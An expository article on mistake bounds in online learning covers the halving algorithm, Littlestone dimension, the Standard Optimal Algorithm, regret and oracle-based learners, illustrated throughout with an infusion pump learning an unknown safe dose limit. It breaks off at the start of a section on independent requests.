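# Mistake bounds and catastrophic errors in online learning

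## The prediction game and what counts as a mistake

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies learners that act while they learn. Inputs arrive one at a time. The learner acts on each one, usually receives the right answer afterwards, and adjusts before the next. There is no separate training phase, so performance counts from the first round. The field's central results bound the number of errors such a learner can make, even when an adversary picks the inputs. These bounds matter to anyone who designs or evaluates a system that keeps learning after release, especially when some of its errors can't be undone.

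The running example is an infusion pump, a medical device that delivers fluids such as insulin, chemotherapy drugs or pain relievers into a patient's body in controlled amounts. Newer "smart" pumps warn the user when a setting falls outside safety limits that people set in advance. Suppose instead that nobody knows the limit. Doses range from 0 to 1, the highest safe dose is somewhere on that scale, and the pump must accept or refuse each requested dose while it learns the limit. How many errors must it make before it finds the limit, and what if one of them kills the patient? The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, including numerous injuries and deaths, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pumps*, and manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in those years. The most common problems were software defects,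 poor user interfaces and mechanical or electrical failures, so these figures illustrate the stakes of the example but are not evidence about learning itself.

### The game, round by round

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, set out the protocol on which most later work builds. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner receives an input.
2. The learner predicts its label, 0 or 1.
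3. The learner finds out whether the prediction was correct.

For the pump, the input is a requested dose, the prediction is "accept" (1) or "refuse" (0), and the label is whether the dose was safe (1) or not (0). A round counts as a mistake when the prediction and label differ. The pump can therefore make a mistake by accepting an unsafe dose or refusing a safe one, and both count equally.

The third step assumes that the label arrives in every round, even when the pump refused and no patient received anything. To get those labels, a real pump would need something like a pharmacist who reviews every request afterwards.

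Even with such feedback, the game is hopeless unless something limits the labels. Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, credits Cover with the argument that an adversary can wait for the learner's prediction and then declare the opposite correct, so that the learner errs in every round. The usual solution is to assume that the learner knows a set of candidate rules in advance, called the hypothesis class, and that some rule in that class fits every label that will appear. Theorists call the second assumption realizability.

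The pump's hypothesis class consists of threshold rules, each of which accepts a dose exactly when it is no higher than some limit θ. Under realizability, the adversary may still choose the true θ and every requested dose, but its labels must be consistent with that θ. If 0.4 is unsafe, for example, 0.6 must be too. This is a strong assumption, because it fails if the pharmacist mislabels a single request, or if the safe limit depends on the patient's weight and the pump's only input is the dose.

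Realizability restricts the labels but not the inputs. In the mildest case, inputs are independent random draws from one fixed distribution, as in classical statistical learning. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2018) contrasts this with the online setting, where nothing constrains the inputs and the next one may depend on what the learner has predicted so far. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) distinguishes oblivious adversaries, who choose the whole sequence in advance knowing only the algorithm, from adaptive ones, who choose each input after seeing everything that has happened so far. For the pump, a fixed test script is an oblivious adversary, and a person who watches its answers and probes where it seems unsure is an adaptive one. The two are equally dangerous to a deterministic learner, because anyone who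 knows the algorithm can compute its answers in advance, so the difference matters only when the learner randomizes.

### Mistake bounds, regret and VC dimension

A learner's mistake bound is a number of mistakes it never exceeds, regardless of how long the sequence is, which rule in the class is true, or who chooses the inputs. Littlestone gives an example of a class with a very small bound, in which each rule labels exactly one input 1 and all others 0. For the pump, suppose that exactly one of 1,000 drug codes is forbidden and nobody knows which. A pump that accepts every code until it makes a mistake will make at most one, because that mistake identifies the forbidden code. A bound of one is as low as a bound can reasonably be, but the mistake it allows is giving a patient the forbidden drug.

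When no rule in the class fits all the labels, a fixed cap on mistakes is out of reach and the usual yardstick is regret:

regret = (the learner's mistakes) − (the mistakes of the best single rule in the class on the same inputs)

If the pump errs 60 times in 1,000 rounds and the best fixed limit would have erred 45 times, its regret is 15. Theorists normally aim for sublinear regret, meaning that regret divided by the number of rounds T shrinks towards zero as T grows. Cover's adversary prevents this too, even when the class contains only two rules, "always accept" and "always refuse". The learner errs in all T rounds, while one of the two rules is right in at least half of them, so the regret is at least T/2.

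Randomizing helps, provided that the adversary must choose each label before seeing the learner's coin flip for that round. Shalev-Shwartz shows that for a finite class of N rules, some learner then has expected regret of at most √(0.5 · ln N · T). With 1,000 possible limits, this bound is about 186 excess errors over 10,000 rounds and about 1,860 over a million, a tenfold increase even though the rate per round falls tenfold. The guarantee therefore allows errors to keep accumulating, which is tolerable for advertisements but less so for doses.

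In the realizable case, the best rule makes no errors, so regret equals the number of mistakes. Bun, Livni and Moran (2021) note in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* that the best guarantee then does not depend on T. It equals the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is computed in the next section.

Learning from independent random examples depends on a different quantity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1. A single dose of 0.5 is safe under a limit of 0.7 and unsafe under a limit of 0.3, but for any two doses, such as 0.3 and 0.6, no threshold makes the lower one unsafe and the higher one safe. If the drug also had a minimum useful dose, the rules would be intervals and the VC dimension would be 2. Intervals can label two doses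 in all four ways, but an interval that includes the outer two of three doses must also include the middle one.

A class is learnable from random examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Chase and Freitag state that, for a dimension d, an error rate ε and a failure probability δ, a sufficient number of examples is the larger of (4/ε) · log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) · log₂(13/ε). With d = 1 and both ε and δ at 1%, about 8,300 labelled requests are enough, whether the pump has 1,000 possible limits or a continuum of them. The guarantee covers only future requests from the same distribution as the sample, so it no longer holds if the hospital opens a children's ward and the mix of requests changes.

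### The halving algorithm

With a finite class and realizability, the obvious strategy is to keep a list of the rules that have agreed with every label so far and follow any one of them. Each mistake removes at least the rule that caused it, and the true rule always survives, so with N rules the learner makes at most N − 1 mistakes. That bound is poor, and Shalev-Shwartz points out that a learner that chooses badly among the remaining rules can actually make that many. Suppose the pump has 1,000 possible limits, from 0.001 to 1.000 in steps of 0.001, and always uses the highest one still on the list. An adversary requests 1.000, then 0.999, then 0.998, and so on, and each dose turns out to be unsafe. The pump gives 999 overdoses before 0.001 is the only limit left.

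The halving algorithm keeps the same list and predicts whatever the majority of the surviving rules predict. When that prediction is wrong, every rule in the majority is wrong and is removed, so the list shrinks by at least half. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M rules remain. The true rule is never removed, so at least one rule remains and M is at most log₂ N. Littlestone adds that the argument still holds if the learner updates its list only after mistakes, since the bound does not use anything learned from correct predictions.

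For the pump, log₂ 1,000 is just under 10, and since mistakes come in whole numbers the bound is 9. A first request of 0.501 splits the list evenly: the 500 limits from 0.501 upwards vote to accept, the other 500 vote to refuse. Say that the pump accepts on a tie and that the dose was unsafe. Then 500 limits survive, and a request of 0.251 splits those evenly in turn. If the adversary continues in this way, the length of the list after each mistake runs

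1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125 → 62 → 31 → 15 → 7 → 3 → 1

and after nine errors the pump knows the limit. Resolution is cheap by this measure, as a scale with a million possible limits costs at most 19 mistakes.

Nine is also the fewest mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee here. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives the optimum for a chain of c thresholds as log₂ c, rounded down. In other classes, the halving bound can be far higher than the number of mistakes the algorithm can actually make. For the forbidden drug code, the bound is also 9, but the algorithm makes at most one mistake.

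Halving may be slow, since in general it has to compute the prediction of every surviving rule in every round. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) describes it as efficient in some structured cases, including thresholds. The pump needs to store only the highest dose known to be safe and the lowest known to be unsafe, and to compare each new request with the midpoint between them. Halving also requires a finite class. If the limit may be any real number between 0 and 1, log₂ N is infinite and the argument gives no finite mistake bound.

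### Why plan for the worst case

It makes sense to judge a pump by its performance against an adversary, even though most hospitals have none, because the alternative requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a system in use rarely meets them. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observes that changes in clinical practice, patient populations and data inputs can all degrade an AI-enabled medical device after release. Manufacturers mostly rely on retrospective tests and static benchmarks, which were not designed to predict behavior under such change. The system itself causes some of the change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases in which people respond to a deployed model. For example, loan applicants alter their payment patterns once a bank scores them, and drivers who follow a recommended route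 congest it. Retraining on the new data helps only until people respond to the retrained model.

Other systems face real opponents, and the spam filter is the standard example. Research on Go programs shows that playing well on average gives little protection against such opponents. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to defend superhuman Go programs by training them on hand-built attack positions, by repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and by changing the network architecture. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program.

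A mistake bound holds for every one of these input sequences, without a forecast of which will occur. It still holds after any change in which doses people request, but not after a change in which doses are safe, because then no single rule fits all the labels and the realizability assumption fails. This is part of the bank's problem, since the old link between applicants' finances and default no longer holds once applicants adapt. Regret remains well defined in such cases, but a learner with low regret can still make many mistakes when even the best fixed rule does badly.

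Worst-case analysis can also be far too pessimistic. The simplex method for linear programming, which Haghtalab and colleagues cite, takes exponential time on contrived inputs but runs quickly in practice. Similarly, a pump whose requests cluster well below the limit might go years without an error that the bound allows.

A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner makes, but not when they occur or how much harm each one does. Littlestone states that it is impossible to tell how early the mistakes will come, because the adversary can repeat one input any number of times before turning to inputs that the learner cannot yet handle. A pump that has processed 100,000 routine requests without error may still make all nine of its mistakes, and under the worst-case assumption its clean record is no evidence that it will make fewer.

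Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors. In the run worked through above, all nine of the halving pump's errors were overdoses. A pump that always uses the lowest limit still on its list accepts only doses that every surviving rule classifies as safe. Under realizability it never gives an overdose, but an adversary can make it refuse a safe dose 999 times. Those refusals delay treatment, which has its own dangers, though staff can often step in. A hospital would still have good reason to buy this pump, even though halving's mistake bound is better by a factor of 111.

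## Computing the worst-case number of mistakes

The halving bound depends only on the number of rules in the class, so it allows nine mistakes for the forbidden drug code when one is enough. An exact figure has to account for how the rules disagree with each other. Littlestone found such a figure, the depth of a certain kind of tree. Under realizability, this depth equals the smallest worst-case number of mistakes that any deterministic learner can achieve.

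### Mistake trees

A mistake tree is an adversary's plan for which inputs to present. Each branching point holds an input, with one edge leading down for each of its two possible labels. In a complete tree, all paths from top to bottom have the same length. A class shatters a mistake tree if, for every such path, some rule in the class agrees with all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the depth of the deepest complete tree it shatters, or infinity if there is no deepest one.

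Suppose, for example, that the pump handles only seven doses, 0.1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. The highest safe dose can be any of these or 0, where 0 means that no dose is safe, so the class has eight rules. The tree starts with a request for 0.4. If that dose is unsafe, the limit is between 0 and 0.3, and the next request is 0.2. If it is safe, the limit is between 0.4 and 0.7, and the next request is 0.6. Either answer to the second request leaves two possible limits, and a third request (for 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the branch) separates them. Each of the eight paths ends at a different limit, so the class shatters this tree and has dimension at least 3.

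The dimension can't be 4. A complete tree of depth 4 has sixteen paths, and any two of them split at an input where they require opposite labels. Each path therefore needs a different rule, and the class has only eight. By the same argument, the dimension of a class with N rules is at most log₂ N.

### Littlestone's theorem

By Littlestone's theorem, if the Littlestone dimension is d, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make d mistakes, and one particular learner never makes more than d.

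If the class shatters a complete tree of depth d, an adversary can force the learner to make d mistakes. Starting at the root, the adversary presents the input at the current node, waits for the prediction, declares the opposite label correct and moves down the edge for that label. The learner is wrong in all d rounds, and some rule in the class fits every label because the class shatters the tree. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can work out the whole path in advance and fix the true rule before the first round.

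The Standard Optimal Algorithm (SOA) matches this bound. Like halving, it groups the remaining rules by the label they give the new input, but it predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension instead of the group with more rules.

To see why that is enough, suppose the surviving rules have dimension d and the new input is x. The two groups cannot both have dimension d. If they did, each would shatter a complete tree of depth d, and placing x above the two trees would produce a tree of depth d + 1 that the survivors shatter, contradicting the assumption. So at least one group has dimension at most d − 1. When SOA errs, the group that survives is the one it did not follow. That group's dimension was no larger than the other's, so it is at most d − 1. Each mistake thus lowers the dimension by at least one. At dimension 0 the surviving rules agree on every input, and since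 the true rule is among them, SOA can make no further mistakes.

On the small pump, SOA only has to count limits, because c consecutive limits have dimension log₂ c, rounded down. A request for 0.4 splits the eight limits into two groups of four, and Littlestone's version predicts 0 in a tie, so the pump refuses. If 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 arrive in that order and all prove safe, it makes three mistakes, all refusals. A version that accepts in a tie has the same mistake bound under the theorem, but its three mistakes would be overdoses if 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 arrived in that order and were all unsafe.

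Refusing in a tie doesn't rule out overdoses either. If the first request is for 0.3, the three limits below it have dimension 1 and the five limits from 0.3 upwards have dimension 2, so SOA accepts under either tie-breaking rule. If the dose is unsafe, the limits 0, 0.1 and 0.2 remain. SOA then accepts a request for 0.1 for the same reason, which can cause a second overdose.

Littlestone also describes a way to make such errors during review instead of at the bedside. Suppose that before each change the pump submits its complete current rule to a reviewer, who either confirms it or names a dose on which it is wrong. A learner with mistake bound M then reaches the correct rule after at most M + 1 submissions, because every counterexample is an input on which it would have erred. The pump with 1,000 possible limits would need at most ten submissions. However, the reviewer must be able to recognize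 a wrong rule and find a dose that shows the error, which is hard if nobody knows the limit.

The two-sided argument adapts to other games. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies a learner that sees a distorted input, such as a dose that a nurse has slightly mistyped, and afterwards finds out the intended input and its correct label. Each branching point of the tree now holds two intended inputs, one for each label, that could both have produced what the learner saw. The depth of the deepest such tree again equals the optimal mistake bound, provided that some rule in the class is right on every permitted distortion of every intended input.

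### Comparison with class size and VC dimension

The Littlestone dimension lies between the VC dimension and log₂ N. The lower bound holds because, if a class can label v inputs in every possible way, an adversary can build a complete tree of depth v by asking about the first input at the top level, the second at the next level, and so on. Trees are more powerful than sets because the next question may depend on the last answer. For example, the small pump's tree continues with 0.2 after one answer and 0.6 after the other, and no fixed pair of doses would produce a complete tree.

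| Class | log₂ of the number of rules | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest safe dose, 8 possible limits | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Highest safe dose, 1,000 possible limits | 9.97 | 1 | 9 |
| One forbidden code among 1,000 | 9.97 | 1 | 1 |
| One forbidden dose anywhere from 0 to 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Range of acceptable doses among 1,000 | 18.9 | 2 | 18 |

The table's fourth class shows that the number of rules can be a very poor guide to the number of mistakes. Suppose a fault makes exactly one setting between 0 and 1 dangerous. There are infinitely many candidates, but if the input at the top of a tree is the dangerous one, only one rule remains and that branch can't divide again. The dimension is therefore 1, and SOA accepts every setting until its first and only mistake. Similarly, for straight lines in a plane, a learner that predicts "not on the line" unless the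 points it has already seen show otherwise errs at most twice, because two points determine the line.

SOA and its guarantee carry over to infinite classes of this kind. Chase and Freitag point out that logicians had studied the same quantity for decades as the Shelah 2-rank, which is finite exactly for the formulas logicians call stable. Stability theory therefore provides many examples of infinite classes with a finite mistake bound. Limits on a continuous scale have no finite mistake bound, as the next section explains.

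A learner that predicts by counting rules can also make more mistakes than necessary. Littlestone gives an example with nine rules, which can be restated using eight drug codes, A to H. Five of the rules forbid a single code each, from A to E. The other four all forbid F, and they differ on G and H in every possible way. When the first request is for F, five rules allow it and four forbid it, so halving allows it. If that is wrong, the four remaining rules can lead to two more mistakes, for a total of three. SOA compares dimensions instead. The five rules that allow F have dimension 1 and the four that forbid it have dimension 2, so SOA refuses. If that is wrong, only one more mistake is possible, and the total never exceeds two.

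### Exact values for intervals

If the drug also has a minimum useful dose, the pump has two unknown ends to find. A binary search at each end suggests roughly 2 log₂ m mistakes for m doses. Daga and Ramu, who know of no earlier exact value, proved that, for m ≥ 3, the best possible guarantee is the larger of these two numbers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

2⌊log₂(4(m + 1)/7)⌋ and 2⌊log₂(2(m + 1)/5)⌋ + 1

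This gives 4 mistakes for seven doses and 18 for 1,000. For a drug with up to j separate acceptable ranges, doubling m + 1 adds exactly 2j mistakes once the scale is fine enough, one for each end of each range. The proof checker Lean has verified the formulas.

Daga and Ramu show that a pump is not an optimal learner if it refuses everything until it learns of one acceptable dose and then searches for both ends of the acceptable range. Most designers would probably build the pump this way. Suppose there are seven doses, from 0.1 to 0.7, and an adversary requests 0.4. The pump refuses, but the dose is acceptable, so this is its first mistake. The lower end may now be any of the four doses from 0.1 to 0.4, and the upper end any of the four from 0.4 to 0.7. Each search can add up to two more mistakes, for a worst-case total of five, one more than the optimum.

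SOA avoids that mistake by accepting 0.4 at the start. The ranges that contain 0.4 have dimension 2 + 2 = 4, the same as the whole class. By the argument about joining two trees, the ranges that exclude it therefore have dimension at most 3. If accepting is wrong, SOA makes at most three more mistakes.

The wait-and-search learner can be forced into one extra mistake for 50,847 of the scale sizes below 100,000, and never into more than one. To do better on those scales, a learner must sometimes accept a dose before it has seen any evidence that a dose is acceptable. That is a poor choice for a pump, because it risks harming a patient to avoid what may be only a needless refusal.

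The optimal learner also makes more mistakes than the wait-and-search learner on ordinary data. When Daga and Ramu drew the acceptable range at random from 4,095 doses and presented the doses in random order, the wait-and-search learner averaged 8.04 mistakes and their optimal learner averaged 10.96. With 4,095 doses, the optimal learner makes 22 mistakes in the worst case.

### Randomized learners and imperfect rules

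Using coin flips that the adversary cannot foresee also lowers the learner's expected number of mistakes under realizability. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best expected mistake bound equals the randomized Littlestone dimension. This dimension is half the largest average length of a random walk down a tree that the class shatters, where the tree may be incomplete and the walk turns left or right with equal probability. The half appears because an adversary that chooses labels by such a walk makes every prediction wrong with probability one half, whatever the learner does.

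For the small pump, this gives 1.5 expected mistakes instead of 3. For 1,000 possible limits, Daga and Ramu's formula for thresholds gives about 4.98 instead of 9. Randomizing can at most halve the deterministic bound, and for some classes it barely lowers it. With one forbidden code among 1,000, the walk ends as soon as a code turns out to be forbidden, so its average length is just under 2 and the expected number of mistakes is just under 1.

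The optimal randomized learner sets its probability p of accepting so that the worst-case expected number of mistakes is the same whichever label is correct. Suppose the small pump's first request is for 0.3. The three limits below 0.3 have a randomized dimension of 0.75 and the other five have one of 1.125, so p is ½(1 + 1.125 − 0.75), or about 0.69. The worst-case expected number of mistakes is then about 1.44 whether the dose is unsafe (0.69 for this round plus 0.75 for the rest) or safe (0.31 plus 1.125).

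These figures are averages, and against an adversary that follows a random path down the depth-3 tree, the small pump still makes all three mistakes in one run out of eight. A lower average is less useful than it appears when a single error can kill. A hospital might also object to a pump that could give two patients different answers to the same request.

The Littlestone dimension keeps its role when no rule fits every label and regret becomes the yardstick. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, describe the standard construction, which Ben-David and colleagues introduced in 2009:

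1. Consider the best rule in the class, judged after all T rounds. If SOA learned from that rule's labels instead of the real ones, it would make at most d mistakes.
2. Nobody knows in which rounds those mistakes would fall, so the learner runs one copy of SOA for every possible set of at most d rounds. Each copy reverses its prediction in its own set of rounds and then treats the result as the correct label.
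3. One copy has the right set and therefore reproduces the best rule exactly.
4. The learner treats the copies as a finite class and randomizes among their predictions, giving less weight to copies that have often been wrong.

There are about T^d copies, so the previous section's bound for a class of N rules, √(0.5 · ln N · T), becomes roughly √(0.5 · d · T · ln T). Alon and colleagues removed the logarithm in 2021, which leaves regret of order √(dT). No learner can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The bound is finite even for the infinite class with one forbidden dose, where d is 1.

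Filmus and colleagues obtained a sharper result for cases where the best rule is nearly right. If that rule errs k times, the optimal regret is of order √(kd) + d, however long the sequence. For the pump with 1,000 possible limits, if the best fixed limit errs 45 times in 1,000 rounds, √(dT) is about 95 and √(kd) + d is about 29, ignoring constants. A deterministic learner does much worse because its mistake bound includes 2k instead of k, so the best limit's 45 errors would account for about 90 mistakes.

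### What it takes to use the number

The dimension is easy to compute for the pump but very hard to compute in general. A program can compute it recursively from a table of all rules and inputs, because the dimension is at least d + 1 exactly when some input divides the rules into two groups that each have dimension at least d. With 1,000 inputs, each level of a naive recursion multiplies the number of cases by 2,000, so nine levels make about 5 × 10²⁹ cases.

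Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, showed that even estimating the worst-case number of mistakes to within a small fixed percentage takes about n^(log n) time for a table of size n, which leaves little room for faster methods. This assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (2022) derives further hardness results from the problem of finding large, fully connected two-sided patterns in a graph.

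SOA is also hard to compute, because it requires computing the dimensions of two groups of rules in every round. Attias and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hasrati and Ben-David, who found infinite classes that a program can list and whose dimension is finite, but for which no program can carry out SOA.

Some structured classes avoid this problem. Daga and Ramu's optimal learner for intervals takes time of order log m per round. Littlestone's example is the Winnow algorithm. Suppose a standard dose is unsafe for any patient with at least one of k risk factors, but nobody knows which of the n attributes in a patient's record are the risk factors. Winnow initially gives each attribute a weight of 1, and it refuses the dose when the weights of the patient's attributes add up to more than n/2. After a wrong refusal, it sets those weights to zero, because none of that patient's attributes can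 be a risk factor. After a wrong acceptance, it doubles them.

Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes. With n = 1,000 attributes and k = 3 risk factors, the bound is 61 mistakes, of which at most 29 are wrong acceptances. Halving would make at most 27 mistakes, but it would consult 166 million rules in the first round, whereas Winnow does about 1,000 simple operations. No learner can guarantee fewer than 24 mistakes. In this case, a designer who chooses Winnow accepts a mistake bound about twice as high in exchange for an algorithm that runs on almost any computer.

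#### Learners that rely on an oracle

For classes without such structure, a designer may still have a routine that fits rules to data. Theorists model the routine as an oracle and count the calls to it. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) contrasts the oracle behind SOA, which must compute dimensions, with a consistent oracle, which only has to find a rule that fits a set of labelled examples. An empirical risk minimization (ERM) oracle returns the rule with the fewest errors on the examples, which is roughly what ordinary training tries to do. A weak-consistency oracle only reports whether any rule in the class fits the examples.

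In these models, the adversary chooses the class, and the learner finds out about it only through the oracle's answers. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) proves that an adversary can force a number of mistakes of order 2^d, however many calls the learner makes to an ERM oracle, compared with d for a learner that knows the class. Daga and Ramu report that, with a consistent oracle, the best known learner makes up to about 256^d mistakes, and no learner can guarantee fewer than 3^d. These lower bounds are for the worst class of a given dimension, so a learner may make far fewer mistakes on a particular class.

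The learner no longer needs exponentially many oracle calls if it sees all the inputs in advance, without their labels. For example, a pump might receive the full list of next month's scheduled doses. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* shows that a number of weak-consistency calls polynomial in the length of the list is then enough.

Without realizability, the number of oracle calls becomes the main obstacle. Earlier methods combined the many-copies construction described above with a base learner that uses an oracle. Since that base learner may make about 2^d mistakes, the number of calls grew like T raised to a power exponential in d. Attias and colleagues reduced the number of calls to order T^(v+1), where v is the VC dimension, with the same regret guarantee.

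They discard a copy as soon as the oracle reveals that no rule in the class could produce its sequence of labels. This removes most copies. Over 100 rounds there are about 2.1 trillion ways to place at most nine mistakes, but thresholds can label 100 different doses in only 101 ways. For the pump, v is 1, so 10,000 rounds would take on the order of 100 million calls. That is a lot, but each call only checks whether the highest dose marked safe is below the lowest dose marked unsafe.

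A learner can make fewer oracle calls if it accepts more regret, but only up to a point. Attias and colleagues proved that if the number of calls Q grows more slowly than √T, the expected regret is at least of order T/Q, even for classes of dimension 1 and with the stronger ERM oracle. In the worst case, a system that calls its fitting routine 100 times in a million rounds would therefore have an expected regret of around 10,000 excess errors, ignoring constants. If the number of calls stays fixed as T grows, regret per round does not shrink towards zero. This result is useful for deciding how often to retrain a deployed system, although it assumes that the learner has no information about the class beyond the oracle's output.

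### Mistake bounds for neural networks

Most systems that keep learning after release use neural networks, but this theory had few results about them until recently. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) derives mistake bounds for networks whose units output only +1 or −1, depending on which side of a boundary their input falls. The bounds assume realizability, meaning that some network of this type produces all the labels.

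Without a further assumption, the number of mistakes has no bound, even for a single unit with a single input, because an adversary can keep choosing inputs closer and closer to the boundary. Daniely and colleagues therefore require every input to lie at least a distance γ, called the margin, from the boundary of every unit in the first layer. The optimal mistake bound then depends on the largest number of points in the input space that flat boundaries can separate from one another while staying at least γ away from every point. Such boundaries put each point in its own cell, and later layers can give the cells any labels, so an adversary can force a mistake at every point.

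That number grows exponentially with the number of inputs when the margin is small. For ten inputs scaled to lie within distance 1 of the origin and a margin of 0.01, it is at least 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion. The corresponding bound holds for every learner, so a better training method can't avoid it.

Either of two stronger assumptions improves the bound. If the labels depend on only k directions in the input space, even unknown ones, the bound falls to about (1.5/γ)^(k+2). With two relevant directions and the same margin, that is about 500 million, regardless of the number of inputs. If instead every unit in every layer has a margin of at least γ, the bound no longer depends on the number of inputs but grows exponentially with the number of layers. For two labels and one hidden layer, it is of order 1/γ⁶, or a trillion at the same margin, ignoring logarithmic factors.

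These results are hard to apply to networks in use. Most practical networks have smooth units, although Daniely and colleagues note that low-power devices, including medical equipment, use two-valued ones. They also argue that similar bounds hold for smooth units that behave like two-valued ones outside the margin. A bigger problem is that the learner behind the bounds takes a weighted vote among an enormous collection of candidate predictors, whereas engineers train a network by gradual adjustment. If a designer replaced the pump's single threshold with a network, the guaranteed limit would rise from nine mistakes to hundreds of millions at best, and even that limit would not apply to a network trained in the usual way.

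## Checking whether any bound exists, and which assumptions restore one

When the pump has 1,000 possible limits, a learner can keep its mistakes to at most nine, and doubling the number of limits adds only one more. If the limit may be any number between 0 and 1, however, no finite bound exists, because an adversary can use simple arithmetic to keep any learner making mistakes indefinitely.

### How an adversary defeats every threshold learner

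The adversary keeps track of the interval in which the limit may still lie. In each round it requests the dose at the midpoint and declares the pump's decision wrong. If the pump accepted the dose, the adversary labels it unsafe, which places the limit in the lower half, and if the pump refused, the adversary labels it safe, which places the limit in the upper half. Every limit in the remaining half fits all the labels so far, so the adversary can repeat this in the next round.

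Five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Limit lies between | Request | Pump's decision | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | accept | unsafe |
| 2 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 | refuse | safe |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.375 | accept | unsafe |
| 4 | 0.25 and 0.375 | 0.3125 | refuse | safe |
| 5 | 0.3125 and 0.375 | 0.34375 | accept | unsafe |

The pump has now given three overdoses and refused two safe doses, and a true limit of 0.32 fits all five labels. Its decisions in the table are arbitrary, but a better rule would only change which half of the interval could still contain the limit. A cautious pump, which refuses every dose not yet known to be safe, would wrongly refuse one dose in every round, starting with 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875.

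Randomizing can at best halve the pump's expected mistakes. If an adversary labels each midpoint by a fair coin flip, the pump makes 500 mistakes on average over 1,000 requests. Some limit still fits all the labels, so the expected regret is also 500, and neither a mistake bound nor sublinear regret is possible. The midpoints form complete mistake trees of every depth, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

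The VC dimension of the same class is only 1, and about 8,300 random examples are enough to learn a limit with 1% error. These results are compatible because a learner that is wrong only in a narrow interval around the limit is seldom wrong on random requests, which rarely fall there, whereas the adversary places every request in that interval.

The argument assumes that the pump must accept or refuse, so it does not cover a learner that may abstain or ask a mentor. Later sections describe that setting.

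### Why thresholds are the usual obstacle

Every class without a finite mistake bound contains something like thresholds. A threshold pattern of length k consists of k inputs and k rules, numbered so that rule i labels input j with 1 exactly when i ≤ j. For the pump, the doses 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, with the same four values as limits, form a pattern of length 4. The inputs need not be numbers. Suppose each edition of a hospital's drug list permits every drug in the previous edition and one more. If the pump has to learn which edition is in force, 1,000 editions give a pattern of length 1,000.

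A class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains arbitrarily long threshold patterns. The logician Saharon Shelah proved this in model-theoretic terms in the 1970s, and Wilfrid Hodges later gave quantitative bounds. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) translated the result into learning theory and gave a combinatorial proof.

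One direction follows from the midpoint attack. The adversary presents the middle input of a pattern of length k. Either label leaves a pattern about half as long, so the adversary can force log₂ k mistakes, rounded down.

The converse is less obvious. Its proof starts with a deep mistake tree that the class shatters and any rule in the class, and colors each node by the label that the rule gives to its input. A Ramsey-type lemma guarantees that the original tree contains an embedded complete tree of about half the depth whose nodes all have the same color. The chosen rule and the input at the top of the embedded tree become the first entries of the pattern. The search then continues below that input, among the rules that disagree with the chosen rule on it. Each step uses about half of the remaining depth, so a tree of depth d provides roughly log₂ d steps.

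*Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (Hatami and Lalov, 2026) gives current versions of both bounds, which a designer can use as a check. If no pattern in the class is longer than 4, the mistake bound is at most 31. If the mistake bound is 9, no pattern is longer than 1,023. Swapping the roles of inputs and rules preserves these patterns, so the swapped class has a finite mistake bound exactly when the original does. Hatami and Lalov prove that if the swapped class has Littlestone dimension d*, the original has dimension at most 1.5 · 9^(d*). Earlier results allowed a doubly exponential gap. ChatGPT generated the proof of the new bound after Yuval Filmus gave it a first version of the paper with a weaker result.

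In practice, an inequality on a continuous quantity is a sign that a class may have no mistake bound. Bun and colleagues point out that classes described by polynomial equations of fixed degree have finite Littlestone dimension, but replacing the equations with inequalities can make it infinite. "Refuse if the risk score exceeds some cut-off" is an inequality, and so is a half-space, a rule that compares a weighted sum of attributes with a cut-off. Kernel methods and neural networks build on half-spaces, so most learning systems in use belong to classes with no mistake bound unless the designer makes further assumptions.

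Finite Littlestone dimension also matters for differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record barely changes what a learning algorithm outputs. Alon and colleagues proved that any class learnable with approximate differential privacy has finite Littlestone dimension, and Bun and colleagues proved the converse. A hospital therefore can't learn a continuous dose limit from patient records with this guarantee if the method has to work for every distribution of doses.

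### Independent requests

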